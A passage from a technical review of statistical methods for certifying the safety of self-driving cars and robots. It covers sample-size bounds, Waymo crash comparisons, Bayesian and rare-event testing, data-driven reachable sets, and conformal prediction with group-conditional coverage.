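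A published limit is therefore valid if it was calculated from the actual number of failures in i.i.d. trials of a system that was fixed beforehand. Quoting ε after more than J trials failed invalidates the limit, as does using the same trials to adjust the system without correcting for it. Readers who have n and k can recalculate the limit.

### Counting deaths and injuries on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the formula for clean trials to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are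 about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

These are minimum distances because they allow no failures. If self-driving cars' true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

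The 11 billion miles figure comes from a normal approximation, which replaces the distribution of the number of deaths with a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this approximation as inaccurate for low crash counts. The approximation is reasonable at 11 billion miles, because the test would record about 100 deaths. But for cars that are 80% safer, the same formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million required even if nobody dies. An exact calculation gives 578 million miles, which allows for up to two deaths.

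#### Injuries

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% below the benchmark. The published differences imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is exact, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction.

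A benchmark for human drivers is never exact. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. It does not make this correction for serious crashes, so the human benchmark for those may be too low.

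In a separate study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from several companies. Because companies must report even very small bumps, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and found this at least possible in 22% of cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. This rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same cities, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower.

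The two comparisons define crashes and correct for under-reporting differently, yet they show almost the same reduction in injuries. One choice of definition is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must file.

Teoh and colleagues also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the whole difference, since Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes, too few to show a difference.

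The mileage therefore gives strong evidence of fewer injuries on surface streets in these cities, averaged over the software versions Waymo used. It doesn't give a failure probability for the newest version, for motorways or for snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that the cars meet the UN rules' standard of driving as well as a careful person.

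#### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a significant difference. It also does not state that its 271.3 million miles were free of deaths, so the distance alone does not meet the condition in the RAND calculation. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three of the recorded crashes were fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain a police report. The table shows the upper limit for each possible count.

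| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The conclusion also depends on the benchmark. The national rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Even with no fatal crashes, the limit would only just match this rate, and it would exceed the estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

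But the national rate counts people killed on all roads, including motorways, while the table counts crashes involving a Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding motorways. This is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, twice the national figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts as two drivers. Against this benchmark, zero or one fatal crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, but two or three would not. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark covers earlier years and a different mix of cities.

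Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had none about a third of the time. The IIHS comparison is therefore very weak evidence about deaths, though it is good evidence about injuries.

Waymo accumulated these miles in a service that was already carrying passengers, so its record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. A developer still needs other evidence to justify the first million driverless miles.

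### Using confidence from before the test

The holdout bound doesn't use anything the team knew before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message from December 2025, one of the City, University of London researchers who revisited RAND's problem argues that this is unrealistic, because any developer would take many precautions that justify some confidence in the vehicle before testing. The researchers' method, conservative Bayesian inference, calculates how much the miles driven add to that confidence.

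Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about the failure probability before the test. Each result then shifts belief towards the values that make that result most likely. Choosing a full distribution is difficult because two reasonable engineers may choose different ones and get different answers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the team commits only to a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.1%". The team then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

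Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most ε, and the team starts with a belief θ that the system meets a stricter goal, ε₀. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior is the one that puts all of θ exactly at ε₀ and the rest just above ε. Good systems are then as hard as possible to tell from bad ones. The belief that the system meets the requirement becomes

θ(1 − ε₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

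For a requirement of 1% and a goal of 0.1%, the number of clean trials needed to reach 95% belief depends strongly on θ.

| Belief in the 0.1% goal before testing | Clean trials for 95% belief in the 1% requirement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

A team that starts with 90% belief needs 83 trials instead of 299, but one that starts with 50% needs more trials than the holdout bound requires. If the goal is no stricter than the requirement, trials without failures don't raise the belief, because the least favourable prior puts good and bad systems on either side of the same value. The 95% here is a degree of belief about this system rather than a success rate of the sampling procedure.

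The reduction in trials therefore depends on evidence for the prior belief, such as design reviews, simulations or the record of an earlier model. If an assessor accepts a prior belief of only 50% instead of 90%, 83 clean trials are far too few. The test data cannot resolve this disagreement, because the prior belief is formed before the test.

The method is also very sensitive to failures. In its simplest form, the prior may put all the favourable belief on a system that never fails, so a single failure reduces the belief that the requirement is met to zero. Teams can prevent this by assuming a lower limit on the system's possible failure rate, but they then have to defend that extra assumption. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that in an invented example, two accidents in 500 miles made the conclusions too pessimistic to be of much use.

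Popov, who has developed an alternative, also objects to using one failure probability for all driving conditions. His method estimates the failure probability in each condition and how often the car meets that condition. In his example, a car drives 100 miles without an accident, but 45 of those miles are in the most dangerous of five conditions, which was assumed beforehand to make up only 10% of driving. The estimated accident probability falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from 0.23% to 0.30% per mile because the dangerous condition is more common than assumed. Counting only total miles and accidents would give a lower overall estimate after the same drive.

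### Making failures more common in simulation

Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing and simulation among the alternatives to driving billions of miles. Simulated trials are easy to run, but in a plain simulation nearly all of them are uneventful. Rare-event simulation produces dangerous encounters more often than they occur on the road, then corrects the estimate for their higher frequency.

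The most common method is importance sampling. The team draws scenarios from an altered distribution and weights each one by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

For example, suppose another car cuts in very closely in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the self-driving car crashes in 10% of these cases but never otherwise. Its crash probability is 1 in 100,000 per encounter. To estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, the team needs about 100 crashes, which takes about 10 million ordinary encounters. If the team makes half the simulated encounters close cut-ins, each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 5% of the runs then end in a crash, so about 1,900 runs give the same precision.

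This saving of more than 99.9% depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails to see a fallen cyclist, which causes a crash in 1 of 10,000 ordinary encounters. The test includes only 950 ordinary encounters, so there is a 91% chance that none of them reveals this fault. In that case, the team would report about 1 crash in 100,000 encounters, when the true rate is 11 times that. The standard error would not reveal the mistake, because it reflects only the crashes that occurred in the test.

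A distribution-free bound cannot rely on this assumption. To show with 95% confidence that crashes in ordinary encounters are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the team still needs about 300,000 ordinary encounters without a crash. Extra cut-ins do not reduce that number. Importance sampling is therefore better for measuring a known danger precisely than for ruling out unknown ones.

Splitting divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. To estimate how often two ships collide, a team might first run simulations to see how often they come within 500 metres. It then restarts many simulations from those situations to see how often the ships come within 100 metres, and restarts again from there to see how often they collide. If each of the three stages has a probability of 1%, these multiply to a collision probability of one in a million, but a few thousand runs per stage can give a reasonable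 estimate.

Every later run starts from a situation found in an earlier one, so the stages are not independent. If the first stage produces only 20 close approaches, a million restarts will give precise estimates for those 20 but still miss other ways of getting close. The factory-robot calculation by Thumm and colleagues had a similar weakness. Splitting also requires a measure of progress towards failure. Distance works for ships that approach each other gradually, but not for a pedestrian detector that suddenly stops detecting someone.

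Both methods add assumptions about the simulator to the usual sampling assumption. As in scenario-based testing, the team must know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real traffic, and the simulated vehicle must fail in the same situations as the real one. The second assumption is particularly hard to check for rare events, because engineers have few recordings of near-collisions to compare with the simulation. Popov's list of unsolved problems includes the effect of imperfect simulators and how to combine simulated runs, test-track trials and real driving in one estimate.

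## Estimating where a system can go from sampled runs

A holdout bound covers the whole system, but it does not show which positions and speeds lead to a crash. A planner needs this information to avoid danger. Engineers can work it out from a reachable set, which contains all the states a system can reach within a given time.

### Why exact computation usually fails

Suppose a car is driving at 9 to 11 m/s, and its controller may brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After two seconds, the car will have travelled 14 to 26 metres and will be moving at 5 to 15 m/s. It cannot hit a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead within those two seconds, whatever the controller does. The reachable set excludes some combinations of these distances and speeds. For example, a car that has covered 26 metres must have accelerated throughout, so it cannot be moving at 5 m/s.

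Engineers also work backwards from a collision. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the system will collide even with the best possible control, and the remaining states form the safe set. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. If it has no room to swerve, every state with an obstacle closer than the stopping distance is in the tube.

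Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute these sets, solves a differential equation on a grid of states to find how close the system would come to a collision from each state under the best control. With 100 grid values per variable, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points, but three cars with three variables each need a billion billion. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five variables. The method also needs the system's equations, which a team may not have if it can only run a simulator or a neural-network controller.

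### Fitting a set to sampled runs

A team can estimate a system's reachable set by running the system many times. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, use a method that imposes a requirement on sampled cases instead of all possible cases.

1. Choose a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances such as wind.
2. Draw N independent runs from it and record where each one ends.
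3. Choose a family of shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and find the smallest one that contains all N end states.
4. Calculate a limit on the chance that a new run will end outside this shape.

The limit has to account for the team having fitted the shape to the same runs. For example, a box around the car's position and speed has four sides, so at most four runs determine it, and removing any other run would leave it unchanged. If the team adds a new run and fits a new box to all N + 1 runs, the new run lies outside the old box only if it is one of the runs that determine the new box. All N + 1 runs are equally likely to be among these, so the chance that the new run lies outside the old box is at most 4/(N + 1), averaged over the sampled runs.

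For a shape with p adjustable parameters, this average is at most p/(N + 1). There is also a PAC version. With confidence 1 − δ, a new run leaves the set with probability at most ε if

P(at most p − 1 failures in N trials, if each fails with probability ε) ≤ δ.

This is the Clopper–Pearson condition for a test with p − 1 failures, so fitting a box with four sides takes as many runs as a holdout test with three failures. The theorem requires a convex problem, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Fitting a box or an ellipsoid can be set up as a convex problem.

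The table shows how many runs are needed to limit the chance of leaving the set to 1% with 95% confidence.

| Shape | State variables | Parameters | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 4 | 773 |
| Ellipsoid | 2 | 5 | 913 |
| Box | 12 | 24 | about 3,250 |
| Ellipsoid | 12 | 90 | about 10,600 |

The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of state variables for a box, but roughly with the square of that number for an ellipsoid that can tilt in any direction. A tilted ellipsoid may fit the end states more closely, so the team has to decide whether a tighter set is worth the extra runs. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler but more cautious formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p), which would require 18,600 runs for the last row.

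#### Discarding extreme runs

One freak gust can make the fitted set much larger. The team may discard such runs and fit a smaller set, but this weakens the guarantee. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a bound for when the team repeatedly removes all the runs that determine the current set. With N sampled runs, p parameters and k discarded runs, the average chance of leaving the set is at most (k + p)/(N + 1), so discarding a run raises the bound as much as adding a parameter.

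For example, a team might use 999 runs to estimate the range of positions that a car can reach. The range has two parameters, its nearest and farthest points, so the average chance that a new run leaves it is at most 0.2%. If the team discards the two nearest and two farthest runs, the limit rises to 0.6%. Other ways of choosing which four runs to discard can require a higher limit.

#### Curved sets

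Many reachable sets are curved or have hollows, so a box or ellipsoid fits them badly. For more flexible shapes, a team can fit the set first and then count how many runs determine it. This "wait-and-judge" method is slow because the team has to refit the set without each run in turn. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with fitting the set to some of the runs and testing it on the rest.

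Both methods used 3,000 runs and a confidence of 1 − δ, with δ = 10⁻⁹. For a simulated drone with six state variables, wait-and-judge took about 5.5 hours and limited the chance of leaving the set to 5.1%. Fitting on 1,000 runs and testing on the other 2,000 took less than a minute and gave a limit of 1.9%, for a set of almost the same size. This was the best of nine splits, but a union bound over all nine only raises δ to 9 × 10⁻⁹. The limit was much higher for uneven splits, at 76.5% with only 10 runs for fitting and 87.4% with only 10 for testing.

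### A neural network that learns the safe set

Fitting a shape to end states shows where a system goes under a given controller. To find a good controller and the states from which it is safe, engineers can train a neural network to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi solution. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, takes a state and a time and estimates how far from a collision the system can stay. Training adjusts the network until its output satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states, so it needs no examples of correct answers. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computation required depends mainly on how complicated the solution is rather than on the number of state variables.

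The network's dangerous mistakes are unsafe states that it classifies as safe. Lin and Bansal use samples to bound how common these are. They treat as safe only the set of states where the network's estimate is above a chosen level. They then draw random states from this set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the collisions. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns the count into an upper bound on the fraction of the set that is unsafe. Raising the level makes the set smaller but usually safer.

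Their main example has three simulated cars that move at constant speed and can only steer to avoid one another. With 3,684,118 samples and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, a set in which no sample collided is at least 99.999% safe. Accepting 731 collisions lowered the guaranteed minimum to 99.974% but made the set 45% larger. An earlier method by the same researchers could only certify sets with no collisions, so a few errors by the network could rule out a large region.

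A trial here is a state drawn at random from the safe set, not an encounter in traffic, so the collision rate on the road could be much higher than 0.026% if the unsafe states include a situation that cars often get into. These errors may well cluster. When Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, the unsafe region changed most where one car was between the other two. They think such states are harder for the network to model.

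For the cars, retraining enlarged the set that is at least 99.99% safe by 2.3%. It helped far more with a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones. Before retraining, Lin and Bansal could not find any set that was 99.99% safe for the rocket. Afterwards, the safe set had a volume of 0.19, compared with 0.37 for the task without no-go zones. The simulations did not include worst-case disturbances, such as a gust at the worst moment, which they leave to future work.

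Changing how the network is trained can also reduce dangerous errors. *ConDR* (2026) trains it to overestimate the unsafe set, so its errors mostly make the controller too cautious.

### Conformal prediction, scenario optimization or holdout?

In a comparison published in April 2026, Dietrich and colleagues show that conformal prediction and scenario optimization can produce the same set. For example, both methods can start with an ellipse already fitted to other runs and adjust only its size. Each new run's score is the size the ellipse would need to contain that run's end state. Conformal prediction sets the size to the score of a certain rank. Scenario optimization discards the k largest scores and uses the largest one left, so the ellipses are identical if the ranks match.

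The test used the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of chaotic motion with two state variables, with ε set at 5% and the confidence at 1 − 10⁻⁹. With 72,347 runs, the two ellipses were nearly identical. With 1,047 runs, conformal prediction reduced the ellipse's area by 3.2, while scenario optimization reduced it by only 0.2.

This difference comes from the choice of rank. The conformal procedure used the rank for marginal coverage, the 996th smallest score, which leaves out 51 runs. Scenario optimization had to meet the much stricter confidence requirement, and a conservative formula allowed it to discard only six runs. The exact condition would have allowed 15, the same number that the rank for calibration-conditional coverage leaves out. With that rank and the exact condition, the two ellipses would also have been the same with 1,047 runs. The paper's conclusion that conformal prediction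 needs more data for a PAC guarantee therefore does not apply to calibration-conditional coverage.

#### Choosing the level after seeing the failures

Dietrich and colleagues share Coppola and Mazo's objection that Lin and Bansal set the conformal error rate from the failures they observed, and they calculate the correction needed to allow this. With 1,500 test runs, the number of failures could be anything from 0 to 1,500. A union bound over these 1,501 possibilities divides δ by 1,501, so the guarantee holds whichever number occurs.

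The table shows the resulting limits on the chance of leaving the set, averaged over 50 repetitions at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| Method | 1,500 runs | 15,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0.0226 | 0.0073 |
| Conformal prediction with the correction | 0.0280 | 0.0084 |

The correction makes the limit 24% higher with 1,500 runs and 15% higher with 15,000. The increase is modest because the limit depends on the logarithm of δ. The holdout bound does not need the correction, so Lin and Bansal's figures are still valid if read as holdout bounds.

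Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the holdout method to get a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization to fit a set and get its guarantee from the same runs. They consider conformal prediction useful for correcting a poor initial set. If the corrected set needs a PAC guarantee, they prefer scenario optimization with a single adjustable size.

#### When the controller changes

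All of these guarantees apply only to runs with the same distribution of starting states and the same controller as the sampled runs. A team that records runs before finishing the controller design may therefore have to collect new data. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by calibrating a model's prediction errors instead of the states.

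One method fits a simple model of the system and uses it to calculate every state that the permitted starting states and commands could lead to. It then enlarges that set of states by a conformal margin for the model's errors, scoring each run by its largest error over all time steps. For a linear system, the controller affects these errors only through inaccuracies in the model. A guarantee of 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 59 calibration runs, however long the runs are. In simulations with new starting states and controllers, average coverage stayed above 99%, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

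### What a set containing 99% of runs can miss

Suppose a gust carries a drone 30 metres across a street in 0.5% of runs. A set that leaves out all of these runs can still contain more than 99% of runs, even though the drone can end up 30 metres outside it. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (July 2026), Liu, Tabbara and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to rule out such gaps.

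The gap is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other. The result requires that the set of starting states has no thin spikes, that every part of it has a reasonable chance of being sampled, and that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast the system's response changes from one state to another. After time T, two runs can then be at most e^(LT) times as far apart as they were at the start.

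For a system with n state variables, the number of runs needed to get within a distance r of the true set grows in proportion to

(e^(LT) × R / r)ⁿ,

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. Liu and colleagues prove that this many runs are enough to leave no gap larger than r, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method based on independent runs can do better on every system in the class. The table gives the minimum from their formula for r = R/10, LT = 1 and 95% confidence.

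| State variables | Minimum runs for the hardest systems |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 210 |
| 6 | about 7.3 million |
| 12 | about 46 trillion |

By comparison, 299 failure-free holdout runs limit the chance of leaving the set to 1%, regardless of the number of state variables. Doubling the run length T in this example would also multiply the minimum for six variables by about 400.

These figures are for the worst case, and a particular vehicle may be easier, so Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. According to the measured trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs for the smallest arm, 27 times for the next and 65 times for the largest. They also tried choosing each new starting state to push the outline of the set outwards. This reduced the factors to about 7, 13 and 23, but they still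 grew with the number of variables.

A sampled reachable set can therefore support a claim that few trips will leave it, but a claim that a car can't mount the pavement requires far more data or more knowledge of the system.

### Using a Lipschitz constant to cover every state

A known Lipschitz constant, L, can extend test results to untested states. Suppose a drone may start anywhere in a 10-by-10-metre square and flies past an obstacle in still air. The team knows that moving the start by 1 metre changes the drone's closest distance to the obstacle by at most 2 metres, so L is 2.

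The team divides the square into cells half a metre wide and simulates one flight from the centre of each, 400 in all. Every starting point is within 0.36 metres of a tested one, and the closest distances to the obstacle on flights from those two points differ by at most 0.72 metres. If every test flight clears the obstacle by more than 0.72 metres, the drone will clear it from every point in the square. In general, the smallest margin in the tests must be at least L times the greatest distance from any state to the nearest tested one.

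This guarantee has no ε, because it allows no unsafe states. It also has no δ if the system is deterministic and the team tests on a grid. Samari and colleagues explain that the team can choose starting points at random instead, but random points may leave a large gap, so the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence. Either way, the team has to check the margins after testing, and a single test that passes narrowly may require a finer grid.

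The number of flights again grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 cells per variable, the two-variable example takes 400 flights, six variables take 64 million, and twelve take about 4 quadrillion. A cell's corners are also farther from its centre when there are more variables, so the same cell width requires a larger margin. Every run has to start from a prescribed state, which is usually practical only in a simulator. Formal proofs about neural networks can also cover all states, but they come from analysing the network itself instead of sampling it.

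The Lipschitz constant must be a true upper limit, which can be hard to establish. Liu and colleagues note that calculating one for a neural network can be slow or give a very large value, and that estimates from samples may be too low. Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a drone might pass a tree on the left from one starting point and on the right from another a millimetre away.

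Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use samples so that they don't need to know the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. In a simulated drone race with twelve state variables, they draw pairs of nearby starting states and apply the same commands to both. They then replace the Lipschitz limit with the largest separation recorded at each time step. This makes the safe set less conservative, but the guarantee again allows a small share of unsafe states. Their proof also applies the full risk allowance ε to each time step, although the separation has to stay within its limit at every step. By the union bound, the total risk over 20 steps could be as much as 20 times the stated value.

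During the race, the software tries to enlarge this set near the drone's current state. It simulates flights from random states in a small region at the edge of the set, and shrinks the region if any of them fail. The learned controller flies the drone inside the certified regions, and a conventional planner takes over outside them to steer it back. The drone overtook its opponent safely more often with this arrangement than with the other methods tested. Smith and colleagues have not yet proved a guarantee for the whole procedure of repeatedly shrinking and retesting a region.

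## When a good average hides dangerous cases

The guarantees described so far limit the failure probability averaged over all trials, so they allow failures to cluster in one kind of trial. Suppose a car draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, using the same radius everywhere, calibrated for 90% coverage. The predictor is much less accurate in the dark. In 1,000 encounters, the disc might miss the pedestrian in 70 of the 950 by day and 30 of the 50 at night. Coverage is then 90% overall, but 92.6% by day and 40% at night.

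Collecting more calibration data would not solve this, because night would still make up 5% of the encounters and even a million of them would give almost the same radius. Calibration-conditional coverage does not solve it either, because it averages over all encounters. If the overall miss rate is at most α, a group that makes up a share w of the encounters can have a miss rate of up to α/w. At 90% overall coverage, the disc could therefore miss every pedestrian in a group that makes up a tenth of the encounters.

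### Why no method can cover every individual case

Ideally, the disc would contain the pedestrian at least 90% of the time in any given conditions. Statisticians call this conditional coverage and write it as

P(outcome in the region | conditions = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where x is everything the car knows when it makes the prediction, such as the light level and the pedestrian's speed. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain, no distribution-free method can achieve this with regions of useful size when the conditions vary continuously. They credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

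The proof relies on possibilities that the data cannot rule out. Suppose a team has 1,000 calibration encounters and needs a region for a pedestrian walking at exactly 1.3127 metres per second under 4.206 lux of light. No recorded encounter matches these values. Pedestrians in these conditions may behave like those in similar conditions, or every pedestrian within a tiny range around these values may end up at some distant point. If only one encounter in a billion falls in that range, the 1,000 recorded encounters almost certainly include none, so the method draws the same region in both cases. To guarantee 90% coverage in both, the region must contain the distant point at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other point, however far away, so the region's average size is infinite.

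Engineers could rule out the second possibility by assuming that pedestrians behave similarly in similar conditions, but then the guarantee would no longer be distribution-free.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of encounters. A team can meet it by calibrating one radius at 99.5% overall coverage, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5/5, or 10%. This makes the disc much larger, but they proved that essentially no method can do better. The requirement applies even to arbitrary collections of speeds and light levels that nobody would think to define, and any of these could contain all the misses.

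Regions can be smaller when the requirement covers only a limited set of groups. These can be a fixed list, such as day and night. They can also be all groups of similar encounters, if there is enough data for the number of variables that define similarity.

### Coverage for declared groups

With a fixed list of groups, the team sorts each group's errors separately and sets a threshold for each group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so the groups' proportions in the calibration data do not matter. For example, the team can record extra night drives without invalidating the guarantee.

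Each group needs as much calibration data as the whole dataset did before. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, that is at least 29 encounters per group. If night makes up 5% of traffic and the team records encounters as they arise, collecting 29 at night takes about 580 encounters. If the guarantee must hold in 20 groups at once with 95% confidence, the union bound raises the minimum to 57 per group, or 1,140 in total. Combining conditions creates very rare groups. If night, rain and sharp bends occur independently in 5%, 10% and 20% of encounters, only 1 encounter in 1,000 has all three.

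*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated car whose four wheels steer, drive and brake independently. The researchers simulated lane changes and lane following on 222 stretches of road in Braunschweig, Germany, with the steering and drive working normally, degraded or failed. A neural network predicted a range for how far the car would stray sideways from its planned path. They calibrated the range on 4,000 runs and tested it on another 4,000.

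| Calibration | Coverage on straighter lanes | Coverage on more curved lanes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 94.3% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| A threshold for each group | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% |

A single threshold met the 90% coverage target overall, but the miss rate was 2.7 times as high on curved lanes as on straighter ones. Some of these misses were harmless because the car strayed less than the predicted range. Separate thresholds widened the ranges on curved lanes and narrowed them on straighter ones. The test runs appear to come from the same 222 stretches of road as the calibration runs, so the result is weak evidence about other roads.

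Reuter and colleagues found no established method for choosing the groups. They argue that a good grouping variable makes the error harder to predict, not necessarily larger. They ranked candidate variables with statistical tests and chose lane curvature because it gave the best results in training. The guarantee holds only for each of these two groups as a whole, so coverage could still be poor on bends when two wheels can't steer.

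Other researchers have chosen groups differently. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrate separately for different driving scenarios, such as intersections and roundabouts. The algorithm in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) learns from images how to divide the robot's situations into groups. A team can look for groups it has overlooked by using the measures in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), which show how far a method is from conditional coverage and come with free software to compute them.

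### Coverage for unsafe cases: a driving monitor

Teams can also group cases by their true outcome, or label. If violations are rare enough, a monitor that never raises an alarm can meet the guarantee described earlier for runtime monitors. Label-conditional coverage prevents this by limiting missed alarms among the unsafe trials alone. The team sorts the scores of its unsafe calibration cases separately, so it needs enough of those cases, no matter how many safe ones it has.

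*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a car in the CARLA simulator. It uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. The researchers gave the model a front-camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

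The monitor uses a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a collision from the network's internal state just before it answers, not from the answer itself. The method sets the threshold for each new image by locally weighted calibration, which gives more weight to calibration images with similar internal states. This step has no guarantee of its own, so the method adds a correction for each label, computed from separate data. The resulting guarantee covers unsafe cases as a group, but not each kind of unsafe scene. The local step used 19,528 frames, 2,615 of them unsafe, and the correction used another 5,606, 856 of them unsafe.

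The team tested two models, Qwen and Cosmos, on 15,321 frames from new scenarios. The target was to flag 90% of unsafe frames.

| Method | Unsafe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Local weighting, same correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds for each label, no local weighting | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
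| Local weighting and separate corrections | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method came close to the target but raised an alarm on about half of all safe frames. About 16% of the test frames were unsafe, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult. If only 1 planned path in 1,000 led to a collision and the alarm rates on safe and unsafe frames stayed the same, fewer than 1 alarm in 400 would be genuine.

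If the frames were exchangeable, separate thresholds would flag about 90% of unsafe frames even without local weighting. They flagged only about 80%, so the calibration and test scenarios must have differed in ways that mattered. Local weighting made up the shortfall here, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would in other scenarios. Marques and colleagues collected all 40,455 frames from only 30 scenarios, and they acknowledge that frames from the same drive are correlated, which breaks exchangeability. They also acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the settings of the local step.

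Calibrating a separate threshold for each class can make prediction sets larger or smaller on average. *CHOIR* (2026), which predicts the severity of crash injuries, explains that a single threshold makes the sets too small for hard classes and larger than necessary for easy ones. Separate thresholds enlarge the sets that are too small and shrink those that are too large.

### Ben Recht's criticism and two replies

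In 2024 the computer scientist Ben Recht criticised conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his objections. Recht argues that marginal guarantees are often not very useful, because people want to know about the case in front of them, and that acting on a prediction can change the distribution the guarantee relies on. He also objects that researchers focus on coverage and neglect the width of the prediction regions.

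He also argues that if people can correct a bad decision later, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct."

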